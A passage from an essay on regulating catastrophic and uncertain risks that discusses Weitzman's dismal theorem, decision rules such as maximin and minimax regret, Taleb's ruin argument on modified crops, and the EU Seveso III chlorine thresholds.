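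Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, proposed capping marginal utility at a very high level, perhaps a multiple of the value of a statistical life. Expected marginal utility is then finite however fat the tail is. He added that a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

Pindyck used formulas to compare a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution for warming this century, each with about a 10 percent chance of exceeding 4.5°C. In the table, η is 2, and marginal utility is 1 without warming and stops rising at the temperature in the first column. A higher average marginal utility means society should pay more to prevent warming.

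| Marginal utility stops rising at | Consumption left at that point | Average, thin tail | Average, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 17% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 5% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| No limit | – | 13.0 | Infinite |

With the limit at 5°C, the thin-tailed distribution gives the stronger case for action because it puts more probability on moderate warming. It gives a 36 percent chance of warming above 2°C, compared with 23 percent for the fat-tailed distribution. Ordinary bad outcomes can therefore be reason enough to act, and it would be a mistake to worry only about fat tails.

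Pindyck is right that a bound removes the infinity, but the table also supports Weitzman's answer that the result then depends on the bound. Weitzman called infinity "a side show" that had distracted economists from the real problem, that their results depended on assumptions they could not check. The thin-tailed average hardly changes once the limit is above 10°C. The fat-tailed average rises by more than 60 percent when the limit moves from 10°C to 20°C, and an economist has little basis for choosing between those two limits.

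Millner (2013), in *On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks*, sorted objections to the theorem by whether they concerned its relevance to cost-benefit analysis, its fat tails or its utility function. In the working-paper version, he accepted that the objections about relevance and fat tails are formally valid. The result nevertheless depends mainly on the welfare function. For example, if society faces a 1-in-200 chance of losing all consumption and η is 0.5, utility at zero consumption is finite, and society should pay about 1 percent of its consumption to remove the chance. If η is 2 and λ is 1,000, it should pay 83 percent. If η is 2 and there is no minimum level of consumption, it should pay everything.

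All three cases have the same probability but differ in how much worse the end of civilisation is than an ordinary loss. Climate scientists cannot determine how much worse it is, because the answer depends partly on ethical questions, such as whether the lives of people who would never be born matter.

### A theorem without a policy

Nordhaus's most useful objection for regulators is that the theorem doesn't include the effects of policy. It shows that the expected loss can be enormous, but a regulator needs to know how much of that loss a particular measure would prevent. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, for example, they would not affect the choice of policy, however much harm they could do.

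The accident example also shows that the cap matters only for measures that affect the largest losses. When a is 0.8, a measure that prevented only the first thousand units of each loss would be worth 16 units per accident, whether the cap was a thousand or a billion. A measure that reduced every loss by a tenth would be worth 1.6 units per accident with the lower cap and 31 with the higher one.

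Nordhaus also objected that there are many possible catastrophes, and that anyone who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety". Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, called this "rhetorical excess". He counted about half a dozen serious candidates, including biotechnology, pandemics and runaway computer systems, and did not think climate risks should be ignored just because other threats might deserve the same treatment.

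Weitzman thought genetically modified crops less worrying than climate change. He argued that they are unlikely to overrun wild plants, because natural selection has already eliminated countless mutations and the traits farmers want rarely help a plant survive in the wild. This argument is reasonable for ordinary modified crops but not for gene drives, which can spread even when they greatly reduce the number of offspring their carriers have.

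Another possible reply is to wait for better information, which Weitzman agreed would be a good strategy if societies could quickly reverse their mistakes. But carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere too long for that. Citing a study by climate scientists, Weitzman calculated that if its concentration peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, it would still be about 650 a century later and 500 after a thousand years. Very persistent chemicals pose the same problem, because a ban does little to remove what has already built up.

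Weitzman also argued that a policymaker who gives equal credence to a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model should lean towards the fat-tailed one. He compared the policymaker to a homeowner who gets conflicting advice about fire insurance and would be unwise to decide by tossing a coin. The comparison is fair as long as the remedy is as safe as insurance, but some remedies for climate change have fat tails of their own, as Weitzman recognised when he mentioned nuclear power and geoengineering.

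### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Sometimes scientists can calculate the probability of a catastrophe, and the result is so small that the stakes hardly seem to matter. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such a figure is only the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The theory could be wrong, the model could leave something out, or someone could have made an arithmetical mistake. The full probability is:

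(chance the argument is sound × chance of disaster if it is) + (chance it is flawed × chance of disaster if it is)

Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared could create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^(−40), although physicists had not published a figure. If the safety argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is one in a million, the full probability is one in a billion, which is 10^31 times the original figure. With 8 billion people at risk, the expected toll rises from practically zero to eight deaths.

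A more precise calculation would not reduce the full probability, which would still be one in a billion even if physicists lowered their figure to 10^(−50). They could reduce it by finding a second argument that did not share the weaknesses of the first. If each argument had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million.

Ord and colleagues are right that nobody should take a figure like 10^(−40) at face value. Their point matters much less for ordinary risks, because if the calculated probability is one in a hundred, a one-in-a-thousand chance of error can raise it by at most about a tenth. For benzene, plausible mistakes would change the estimated cancer risk severalfold, not by a factor of billions.

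But correcting for error introduces another unknown, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. The figure of eight expected deaths rests on a guess of one in a million. If the chance were one in a thousand, the expected toll would be 8,000. If it were one in a trillion, the toll would be far below one death. A very low figure may be reasonable, because most ways of being wrong about black holes would not destroy the Earth, but no experiment can supply that figure.

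The correction could also justify banning almost anything, because no argument for the safety of a new technology is certain to be sound. If tiny probabilities count, someone can demand any sacrifice by describing a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares decisions about artificial intelligence with the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. It adds that decision-makers often have to rely on rough expert judgement, as they did with *Challenger*, because doing nothing is also a choice. This answers the objection for anyone who finds those probabilities credible, but not for a technology whose only alleged danger is that its safety case might contain a mistake.

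### Which objections defeat cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis would not work if an expected loss were actually infinite. Any measure that made the worst outcomes slightly less likely would be worth everything society had, and an analyst could not subtract one infinite expected loss from another. Nordhaus and Pindyck address this case in their replies, and Weitzman agreed that no society would pay an infinite price. He still considered cost-benefit analysis "valuable, even indispensable" for organising information.

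Cost-benefit analysis can still be used despite the other objections, but its results depend on a few numbers that nobody can measure, such as the cap, the shape of the tail and the chance of disaster if a safety argument fails. Analysts can handle some of this uncertainty with break-even analysis. In the accident example with a = 0.8, a rule that costs 5 units per accident is worthwhile if the largest possible loss exceeds 19 units, while one that costs 50 units is worthwhile only if that loss exceeds about 147,000. A regulator might be sure that the worst case is above 19 and have no idea whether it is above 147,000. The analysis would then support the cheap rule but would not settle whether the expensive one is worthwhile.

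Weitzman wanted economists to publish results for many assumptions about extreme outcomes and to be open about how much the answer varied. This is good advice for regulators too. When a rule's benefits exceed its costs under some plausible caps but not others, the choice of cap decides whether the rule goes ahead, and publishing a single estimate hides that choice.

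## Decision rules for when probabilities are missing

Calculating an expected value requires a probability for every outcome, and regulators may not have probabilities they trust for a new technology. Cost-benefit analysis has been central to US rule-making since 1981, but Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) notes that decision science still has no agreed method for analysing uncertain catastrophes. Theorists have proposed several rules that use only the payoffs (how good or bad each outcome would be).

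### The same decision under different rules

Suppose a regulator can allow a new technology, license it under strict conditions, or ban it. The technology may be safe or it may cause a catastrophe. The last column adds the case where the technology is safe and society badly needs it, for example to stop a pandemic.

| Decision | Safe | Catastrophe | Badly needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 100 | −10,000 | 100 |
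| License | 80 | −500 | 80 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | −600 |

Under maximin, the regulator picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If we consider only the first two columns for now, the worst outcomes are −10,000, −500 and 0, so the regulator bans the technology. It would still do so if the value of allowing a safe technology were a million instead of 100, because maximin ignores gains.

The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, averages the best and worst outcomes of each option. If w is the weight on the worst outcome, the scores are:

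- allow: 100(1 − w) − 10,000w
- license: 80(1 − w) − 500w
- ban: 0

The regulator allows the technology if the weight w is below about 0.002, licenses it if w is between 0.002 and 0.14, and bans it if w is higher. The cut-offs would be the same if w were the probability of a catastrophe and the regulator compared the options by expected value. The weight is supposed to express how pessimistic the regulator is, but in a two-state case like this one it stands in for the missing probability. A regulator who can't say whether the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 percent or 10 percent has no obvious basis for choosing between weights of 0.001 and 0.1.

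Under minimax regret, the regulator works out how far each payoff falls short of the best one available in the same state, and chooses the option whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. Banning a technology that turns out to be safe forgoes 100, while licensing one that causes a catastrophe loses 500 more than necessary. The largest regrets are 10,000 for allowing the technology, 500 for licensing it and 100 for banning it, so the regulator bans it.

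Adding the third column lowers the worst outcome of a ban to −600, so maximin now favours licensing. Minimax regret does too, because the largest regret from a ban rises to 700. The Hurwicz rule now favours licensing at every weight, because licensing has both a better best outcome and a better worst one. But licensing is a mistake if a catastrophe is much more likely than a desperate need. If the probability of a catastrophe is 50 percent and that of a desperate need is 5 percent, licensing has an expected value of −210 and a ban −30.

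So adding a single scenario, with no evidence of how likely it is, has overturned a ban. Advocates on either side can usually think of a scenario that suits them. Minimax regret can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the regulator could set up an emergency programme that would gain 300 in a catastrophe but lose 1,000 otherwise. Its largest regret is 1,100, so the regulator would reject it. But including it raises the largest regret from licensing to 800, while the largest regret from a ban stays at 700, so the regulator switches from a licence to a ban.

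Another old suggestion, the principle of insufficient reason, is to treat all states as equally likely. With the three states in the table, licensing then has an expected value of −113 and a ban −200. If the regulator splits the catastrophe into two kinds with the same payoffs, the values become −210 and −150, and the ban is better. This example supports Sunstein (2024), who calls the principle "essentially arbitrary" in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*.

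### When the worst case should decide

Maximin is most plausible when caution costs little. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on this idea in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He took three conditions for using maximin from John Rawls's theory of justice:

- The decision-maker has no reliable probabilities.
- The decision-maker cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
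- The other options have outcomes that are hard to accept.

Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic. In an example of his that Sunstein quotes, one gamble pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Without any idea of the odds, most people would choose the second gamble and give up the chance of an extra $50.

Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops could reasonably meet the conditions. Sunstein doubts that climate change meets the condition about gains, because eliminating the worst case would raise energy prices and probably increase unemployment and poverty. He also calls the crops example "badly out of date". In the table, the conditions might justify a ban in the two-state version if society can easily do without a gain of 80, but they can't in the three-state version, where the ban has a terrible outcome of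 its own. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's principle matches people's intuitions even about central cases, and suggests that a collection of precautionary practices from navigation does better.

Sunstein, who had objected that strong precaution forbids both action and inaction, accepts maximin in a limited form. In the abstract of *Maximin* (2020), he calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but attractive under certain conditions. In a 2024 paper, he considers how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much society gives up by avoiding it. Suppose that allowing a technology, rather than banning it, could bring either net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin requires a ban, but the loss is small enough to risk. If the possible loss were catastrophic and the gain modest, Sunstein would accept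 a ban without knowing the probabilities.

Sunstein points out that a society might face 20 potential catastrophes of unknown probability along with 20 serious but lesser hazards, some with a 90 percent chance of happening. If it spent whatever was necessary to eliminate even one of the catastrophes, it might have nothing left for the hazards that were almost certain to happen. Maximin gives no guidance on when to stop spending. Sunstein nevertheless concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the danger is a real catastrophe of unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He accepts that this may lead to too many precautions.

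### Whether probabilities are ever missing

Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, rejects the premise of these rules. He argues that deep uncertainty is an incoherent idea in practical policymaking, because officials have to choose something and every choice is an implicit bet on how likely a catastrophe is. In the two-state example, a regulator who licenses the technology is acting as if a catastrophe had a probability between 0.2 and 14 percent. He argues that it would be better to state that probability openly and try to improve the estimate.

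Sunstein replies that a probability inferred from someone's choices is not evidence of the real risk. An observer could infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but the dogs may still have no idea how dangerous either is. He agrees that complete ignorance is rare in regulation and that officials can often at least give a range of probabilities.

Phillips-Robins is right that regulators can't avoid the bet, though, as Sunstein points out, making it doesn't tell them the odds. But as in break-even analysis, the regulator in the example needs to know only whether the probability is below 0.2 percent, above 14 percent, or in between. If experts can't agree even on that, attaching a number to the decision adds nothing to what the payoffs already show.

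Phillips-Robins also argues that Gardiner's requirement of a realistic threat depends on probabilities, because officials need them to set the threshold. Sunstein concedes in a footnote that anyone who calls an outcome unrealistic has made some judgement of probability. That weakens the claim that maximin works without probabilities, although deciding whether a threat is credible is much easier than estimating its probability.

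A more damaging objection to maximin is that real policies seldom eliminate the worst case. No policy can remove all risk of a pandemic, for example. If someone could develop the banned technology illegally and cause the same catastrophe, all three options in the table would have a worst outcome of −10,000. Maximin would then rank them equally, even if a ban made the catastrophe a thousand times less likely.

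Caution can also be defended when the probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (Buchak, 2023) distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on bad outcomes. Ambiguity aversion means assuming unfavourable probabilities when nobody knows the true ones, while risk avoidance means giving bad outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known. The paper concludes that risk avoidance is the better basis for the precautionary principle. In the two-state example, a regulator who knew that the chance of a catastrophe was 0.1 percent would allow the technology on expected value, and would still allow it after giving the catastrophe five times its normal weight. On this view, better estimates would not remove the case for precaution, but would show how much extra weight it required.

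### The value of waiting

Regulators can sometimes postpone a decision until they know more. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed how to include that possibility in cost-benefit analysis. Economists call the benefit of waiting quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that a government could clear for farming. If the government waits, it can still clear the forest later, but clearing destroys the forest for good. Waiting is therefore valuable if scientists may discover in the meantime what the forest is worth.

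In the earlier example of a technology with two possible states, assume a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe and, for now, no option of licensing. Allowing the technology immediately has an expected value of 49.5, and banning it has a value of zero. A study would delay the benefits, reducing their value by 20, to 80, but would show for certain whether the technology was safe. The regulator would then allow it only if it was safe, so waiting has an expected value of 0.995 × 80 = 79.6. The quasi-option value is the difference between that and the value of the best immediate choice, or 30.1.

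If licensing is also available, it is worth 77.1 and reduces the gain from waiting to 2.5. A licence that prevents most of the damage can make further study much less urgent.

This method supplements expected value, but a regulator may need only a rough idea of the probability. With a perfect study, waiting for the results is better than immediate approval if the chance of catastrophe is above about 0.2 percent, and better than a permanent ban unless catastrophe is certain. The quality of the study matters more than the exact probability. At a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe, the study would have to identify at least 40 percent of dangerous technologies, with no false alarms, for waiting to be better than immediate approval.

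Waiting has no value if nobody can learn anything in the meantime. Option value supports delaying a gene drive release while researchers answer the questions they can study in containment, but not waiting indefinitely for an answer that only a release could provide.

Delay can have irreversible effects too. Postponing climate policy lets governments keep money they could not recover once they had spent it on cutting emissions, but it also allows more warming. The OECD chapter found few estimates of how much quasi-option value matters in practice. A study of Costa Rican forests found that this value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

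### Repeated exposure to ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, give a different reason not to rely on cost-benefit analysis. Ruin, in their sense, is a loss from which a system can't recover, such as the extinction of humanity. If each exposure has the same independent chance p of causing ruin, the chance of ruin after n exposures is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at one in 10,000:

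| Exposures | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

A risk of ruin that seems acceptable once will also seem acceptable the next time, and a society that keeps accepting such risks will almost certainly be ruined. Taleb and colleagues conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable. They add that ruin does infinite harm because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit can outweigh it.

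The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the risk from each exposure does not fall quickly. If each exposure were half as dangerous as the one before, starting at one in 10,000, the total chance of ruin would never reach one in 5,000. The argument also supports limiting total risk better than it supports avoiding every risk. A society that wanted to keep its chance of ruin below 1 percent over 1,000 exposures could accept about one in 100,000 each time. But to enforce that limit, it would need the probability estimates that Taleb and colleagues want to do without.

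Refusing a risky technology can also make ruin more likely. Suppose natural threats have a one-in-5,000 chance of destroying civilisation each year, and a new technology would halve that chance but add a one-in-20,000 annual risk of its own. Over 1,000 years, the chance of ruin is about 18 percent without the technology and 14 percent with it. If ruin counted as an infinite harm, the two options would look equally bad. Taleb and colleagues are wary of such remedies because interventions have side effects. They prefer to remove the cause of a danger, which is often sensible but impossible for asteroid impacts.

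Their principle applies only when harm can spread through a whole system and the distribution of harm has a fat tail. They exclude small-scale nuclear power because engineers have studied its risks extensively and the damage from an accident is local. Taleb disclosed a lecture fee from a US nuclear industry association. The group would decide whether a danger is systemic by analysing how harm could spread, "without computing probabilities". In the terms used for chemicals, this test is a hazard trigger based on the capacity to spread.

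### Whether modified crops meet the test

Taleb and colleagues argue that genetically modified crops meet this criterion. The crops can breed with wild plants, which makes their genes impossible to recall, and they already made up almost 90 percent of US corn and 94 percent of US soybeans in 2014. In traditional breeding, by contrast, a harmful variety tends to die out locally before it spreads widely. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) was generally sympathetic to Taleb's perspective but did not agree with everything Taleb wrote.

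Critics reply that the paper assumes the crops could cause ruin without showing how. Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb ducks out of debate on GMO safety* (2016) makes this objection and adds that a ban would deny people known benefits. In Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb’s odd views on GMOs*, Ropeik points out that none of the studies of harm cited in the paper predicts anything close to the end of life on Earth. The criticism is fair, although the website defends agricultural biotechnology. Harm must spread widely to cause this kind of ruin, but wide spread alone is not enough. For example, a gene that makes weeds resistant to herbicide could spread across a continent and cost farmers a fortune without threatening humanity.

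Taleb and colleagues answer that a lack of observed harm proves little, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not make the game safe. In *Response to review by Trevor Charles re* (2014), they add that they were not statistically analyzing biological experiments. But Russian roulette is known to be dangerous, whereas it is disputed whether modified crops could cause catastrophic harm at all, and biology is relevant to that question.

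They also reject the claim that the crops would prevent famine, because they blame hunger mainly on bad economic and agricultural policy. Even if they are right, the crops could have other benefits that opponents would have to weigh. *Should We Be Worried About GMOs?*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that Taleb's approach goes too far by overlooking benefits and not far enough by missing the real source of systemic risk. It proposes examining the role any novel organism could play in wider systems and how people would cultivate it. This is a better trigger than genetic modification alone because it would cover an invasive plant produced by ordinary breeding and would distinguish a crop that barely survives outside a field from a gene drive.

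The NESS (2014), a sceptics' blog, accepts nearly zero tolerance for risks to civilisation but objects to treating every permanent harm as infinite. Many of the permanent harms that regulators deal with would not threaten civilisation. The loss of one beetle species, for example, is irreversible, but few people would give up all the world's income to prevent a small chance of it.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

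Giving extinction a finite value removes the infinity, but a tiny probability of a vast outcome can still outweigh a certain outcome. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and it is the problem behind Pascal's mugging. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is hard to avoid.

In "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values", Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange looks good, since it multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the chance of getting it by only 0.1 percent. But the person dies that night after 50,000 exchanges, because the chance of getting the prize has fallen below one in 10^21.

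There are only three possible responses. The first is to adopt a reckless theory, under which one should accept the final ticket. The second is to adopt a timid theory, under which at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability. The third is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Beckstead and Thomas note that the same problem arises for harms. A regulator might think a 99.9 percent chance of ten deaths worse than one certain death, a 99.8 percent chance of 100 deaths worse still, and so on. The regulator would eventually have to prefer the certain death to a negligible chance of some enormous toll. If only people alive today count, the steps end at the ninth, a 99.1 percent chance of a billion deaths, because a tenth would require ten billion. The harm can keep growing only if the regulator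 also counts future generations, whose number has no known limit.

Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that letting tiny probabilities dominate decisions is less absurd than the alternatives. He compares saving one life for certain with funding research that has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. He admits that choosing the research seems wrong to him too, but he distrusts such intuitions. In one study he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. These mistakes give regulators a good reason not to dismiss a 1 percent risk, but they are weaker evidence about chances such as one in 10^100, which no regulator could estimate.

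Theories that avoid fanaticism also have strange implications. One way to avoid it is to put an upper limit on how much value the world can contain. Beckstead and Thomas object that helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could then be nearly worthless, just because many wonderful things had happened in distant galaxies long ago. A limit on total harm would similarly make a new disaster matter less if enough people had already suffered elsewhere.

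Phillips-Robins suggests a more practical response: becoming more sceptical as claims become more extreme. If a promised benefit is ten times larger but the claim is a hundred times less credible, the expected value falls to a tenth. He would also require agencies to support any calculation dominated by tiny probabilities with a convincing argument in words. But scepticism defeats Pascal's mugging only if credibility falls faster than the stakes rise, and evidence may not settle whether it does for the most extreme claims.

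Regulators could instead ignore probabilities below a cut-off, such as one in a million. Beckstead and Thomas object that the result depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. A catastrophe with a one-in-100,000 chance would count if treated as one outcome, but would be ignored if an analyst split it into 100 causes with a one-in-ten-million chance each. Combining all the ways one technology could cause a catastrophe would solve that problem, but not Taleb's concern that small risks accumulate. A thousand technologies, each with a one-in-two-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, would all fall below the cut-off, but the chance that at least one of them caused a catastrophe that year would be about one in 2,000.

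## When a crude trigger does better than a risk estimate

Doctors judge a screening test by how many sick people it misses, how many healthy people it alarms and how much it costs. Regulators can judge hazard triggers and risk assessments in the same way. Both methods miss some dangerous activities and flag some safe ones, and the better method is the one whose mistakes and running costs add up to less.

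### An invented example

In this invented example, a regulator oversees 1,000 activities, of which 10 are dangerous. A hazard trigger costs almost nothing to apply, catches nine of the dangerous activities and flags 90 safe ones. Case-by-case risk estimation costs 0.2 units per activity, or 200 in total. It catches seven of the dangerous activities and flags 20 safe ones. Each dangerous activity that the regulator misses does harm H of 1,000 units.

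The totals depend on whether a flagged activity faces scrutiny or a ban. Scrutiny costs 1 unit and always prevents the harm. A ban loses 50 units of benefits if the activity was safe.

| Consequence of a flag | Hazard trigger | Case-by-case estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny | 99 + 1,000 = 1,099 | 200 + 27 + 3,000 = 3,227 |
| Ban | 4,500 + 1,000 = 5,500 | 200 + 1,000 + 3,000 = 4,200 |

Ten of every eleven activities the trigger flags are safe, but this hardly matters if a flag leads only to scrutiny. Checking the 90 safe activities costs 90 units, less than half as much as estimating every risk. The trigger would be cheaper even if missed dangers did no harm, and its advantage grows as H rises.

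If a flag means a ban, the same 90 mistakes cost 4,500 units and estimation is cheaper. The trigger catches two more dangerous activities, but that outweighs its extra false positives only if H exceeds 1,650. A regulator who plans a ban therefore needs some idea of how large the harm would be and how common dangerous activities are. If only one activity in 1,000 were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, H would have to be about ten times as high to justify the trigger.

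A trigger that misses any dangerous activity also does worse when harms are very large. Scrutinising all 1,000 activities would miss nothing and cost 1,000 units, slightly less than the trigger's total of 1,099. If H were 10,000, the trigger's total would rise to 10,099, while universal scrutiny would still cost 1,000. When a missed danger could be catastrophic and scrutiny is affordable, regulators should set the threshold low and accept many more false positives.

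A supporter of risk assessment could object that the example is unfair to estimation, because it assumes that estimation catches fewer dangers than the trigger. A good assessor would also know about the hazardous property, and extra information should not make their judgement worse. If estimation caught nine dangerous activities, as the trigger does, and still flagged only 20 safe ones, banning the flagged activities would cost 2,200 units, against 5,500 for the trigger. If flagged activities were scrutinised instead, estimation would cost 1,229 units, only slightly more than the trigger.

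The objection is right about well-studied dangers such as benzene. Assessors are more likely to miss dangers when manufacturers supply most of the data, when officials must prove harm before they can act, or when nobody has observed the worst outcome. Regulators of a new technology will not know how often either method is wrong. But they can still prefer a trigger for scrutiny if they think it catches at least as many dangers as risk estimates would and if checking its false positives costs less than estimating every risk.

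### Rules and standards

Lawyers debate a similar choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a law against driving too fast for the conditions is a standard. Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed the choice in economic terms and distinguished the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court or official decides what a standard requires afterwards.

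Rules usually cost more to write than standards, because somebody has to work out in advance what the rule should allow, but they usually cost less to apply. Under a standard, people have to predict what an official will decide, and the official has to investigate each case. The better choice depends partly on the number of cases. If a rule costs 500 units to write and 0.1 per case to apply, while a standard costs 50 to write and 1 per case to apply, the rule is cheaper overall only if there are more than 500 cases.

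Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires before they act. This is very important when the harm is irreversible, because a court's ruling after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it. A licensing system can avoid that problem by having officials apply a standard before the activity starts, though applicants must then wait for a decision.

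Rules need not be crude. Kaplow distinguished when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is, and kept that distinction in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A rule can also be based on a risk assessment, as Health Canada's proposed limit for benzene in indoor air is. A law against selling "unreasonably toxic" chemicals would be a standard based on hazard. The advantages of a fixed line therefore favour hazard triggers mainly when regulators know too little to draw a line based on risk.

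Bright lines are easy to enforce because an inspector has to establish only one fact. A gauge can show whether a tank holds more than 10 tonnes of chlorine, but engineers may need months to decide whether the tank is acceptably safe, and lawyers may then dispute their answer for years. A fixed line also leaves less to negotiate. When officials decide case by case, a company may win gentler treatment by exaggerating its compliance costs.

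Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend in *From Principles to Rules* that regulation of the most capable AI systems start with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure. They agree that specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but warn that such rules quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Regulators would closely oversee how developers applied the principles, and would probably write more specific rules over time. The recommendation assumes, among other things, that regulators are better at judging companies' safety practices than at prescribing them, and that developers can cope with the uncertainty.

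That is a good argument against prescribing safety measures before anyone knows which ones work, but a weaker one against using a precise threshold to decide which companies have to take any measures at all. A law can define exactly which companies it covers and still leave open which measures they must take.

### Ten tonnes of chlorine

European law on industrial accidents combines the two in this way. *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) is usually called Seveso III, after the Italian town where an accident at a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. It applies to sites that hold dangerous substances in quantities above set thresholds. Most substances have a lower and an upper threshold, and sites above the upper one have heavier duties. For chlorine, the thresholds are 10 and 25 tonnes.

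| Chlorine on the site | Main consequences |
|---|---|
| Under 10 tonnes | None, unless other substances bring the site within the directive |
| 10 to just under 25 tonnes | The operator notifies the authorities and adopts an accident-prevention policy. Inspectors normally visit at least every three years. |
| 25 tonnes or more | The operator also writes a safety report and an internal emergency plan, and the authorities plan for the surrounding area. Inspectors normally visit every year. |

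The quantities vary with potency, unlike the yes-or-no lists of carcinogens that toxicologists have criticised. A site reaches the upper tier with 150 kilograms of methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, but only with 5,000 tonnes of methanol. The trigger does not depend on where the site is, so ten tonnes of chlorine count the same beside a school as in a desert.

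Once a site has crossed the threshold, the operator's notification must describe anything nearby that could cause an accident or make one worse. An upper-tier operator must also identify possible accidents in its safety report and demonstrate that it has taken the necessary precautions. The authorities can waive the external emergency plan if they conclude from the report that it is unnecessary, but they must give their reasons.

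Operators in both tiers must take "all necessary measures" to prevent major accidents, and must be able to prove to inspectors that they have. This is a standard, so an operator cannot satisfy it by filling in the right forms. A ban is compulsory only when an operator's safety measures are "seriously deficient", although authorities may also close a site that fails to submit its paperwork on time.

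Bans are rare. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), the directive covered 11,059 sites in 2022, about 43 percent of them in the upper tier. National authorities prohibited the operation of 67 sites, or 0.6 percent, between 2019 and 2022. Power stations and fuel depots are among the most common types of site, so banning every site above the thresholds would have been extremely expensive. The same thresholds are a reasonable way to choose which sites to inspect.

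The scrutiny does not always happen on schedule. The directive requires authorities to test external emergency plans every three years, but in 2022 they had not done so for 21 percent of the plans. Governments mostly blamed the pandemic, though some cited shortages of staff or money. The invented example assumed that scrutiny always prevents harm, but an untested plan may fail to prevent it. If scrutiny prevented harm only 80 percent of the time, the trigger's total would rise from 1,099 to 2,899 and estimation's from 3,227 to 4,627. The trigger's total would still be lower, but most of the remaining harm would come from activities that the regulator had already flagged.

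The Commission attributes the low frequency of accidents partly to the directive. It counts 22 major accidents a year from 2019 to 2022, but this includes near misses. The database listed 62 actual major accidents for those four years, or about one a year for every 700 sites, and some investigations were unfinished. Without comparable sites that the directive doesn't cover, these figures can't show how many accidents it prevented.

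Most of the reported accidents happened at upper-tier sites, as one would expect if large quantities are a good sign of danger. But the reporting criteria also partly explain this, because they include the amount of the substance involved, and large sites have more to spill.

### Staying just below the line

A threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. A water company that keeps 10.5 tonnes of chlorine could escape all the directive's lower-tier duties by keeping 9.9 tonnes, which would reduce its stock, and so the largest possible leak, by about 6 percent. If many companies did the same, sites would cluster just below 10 tonnes, and the regulator would no longer monitor places nearly as dangerous as those it inspects.

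Some of this avoidance is useful. A company that cuts its stock from 30 tonnes to 9 makes its worst possible accident much smaller, which is the purpose of the law. But it may then need more frequent deliveries. That would move part of the danger from a tank that inspectors visit to road or rail transport outside the site, where other laws apply instead of the directive.

The counting rules make some forms of avoidance harder. They use the largest quantity likely to be present at any one time, so a company can't average a full tank with an empty one. They also cover the whole site under an operator's control, so dividing the chlorine between two buildings there doesn't lower the total.

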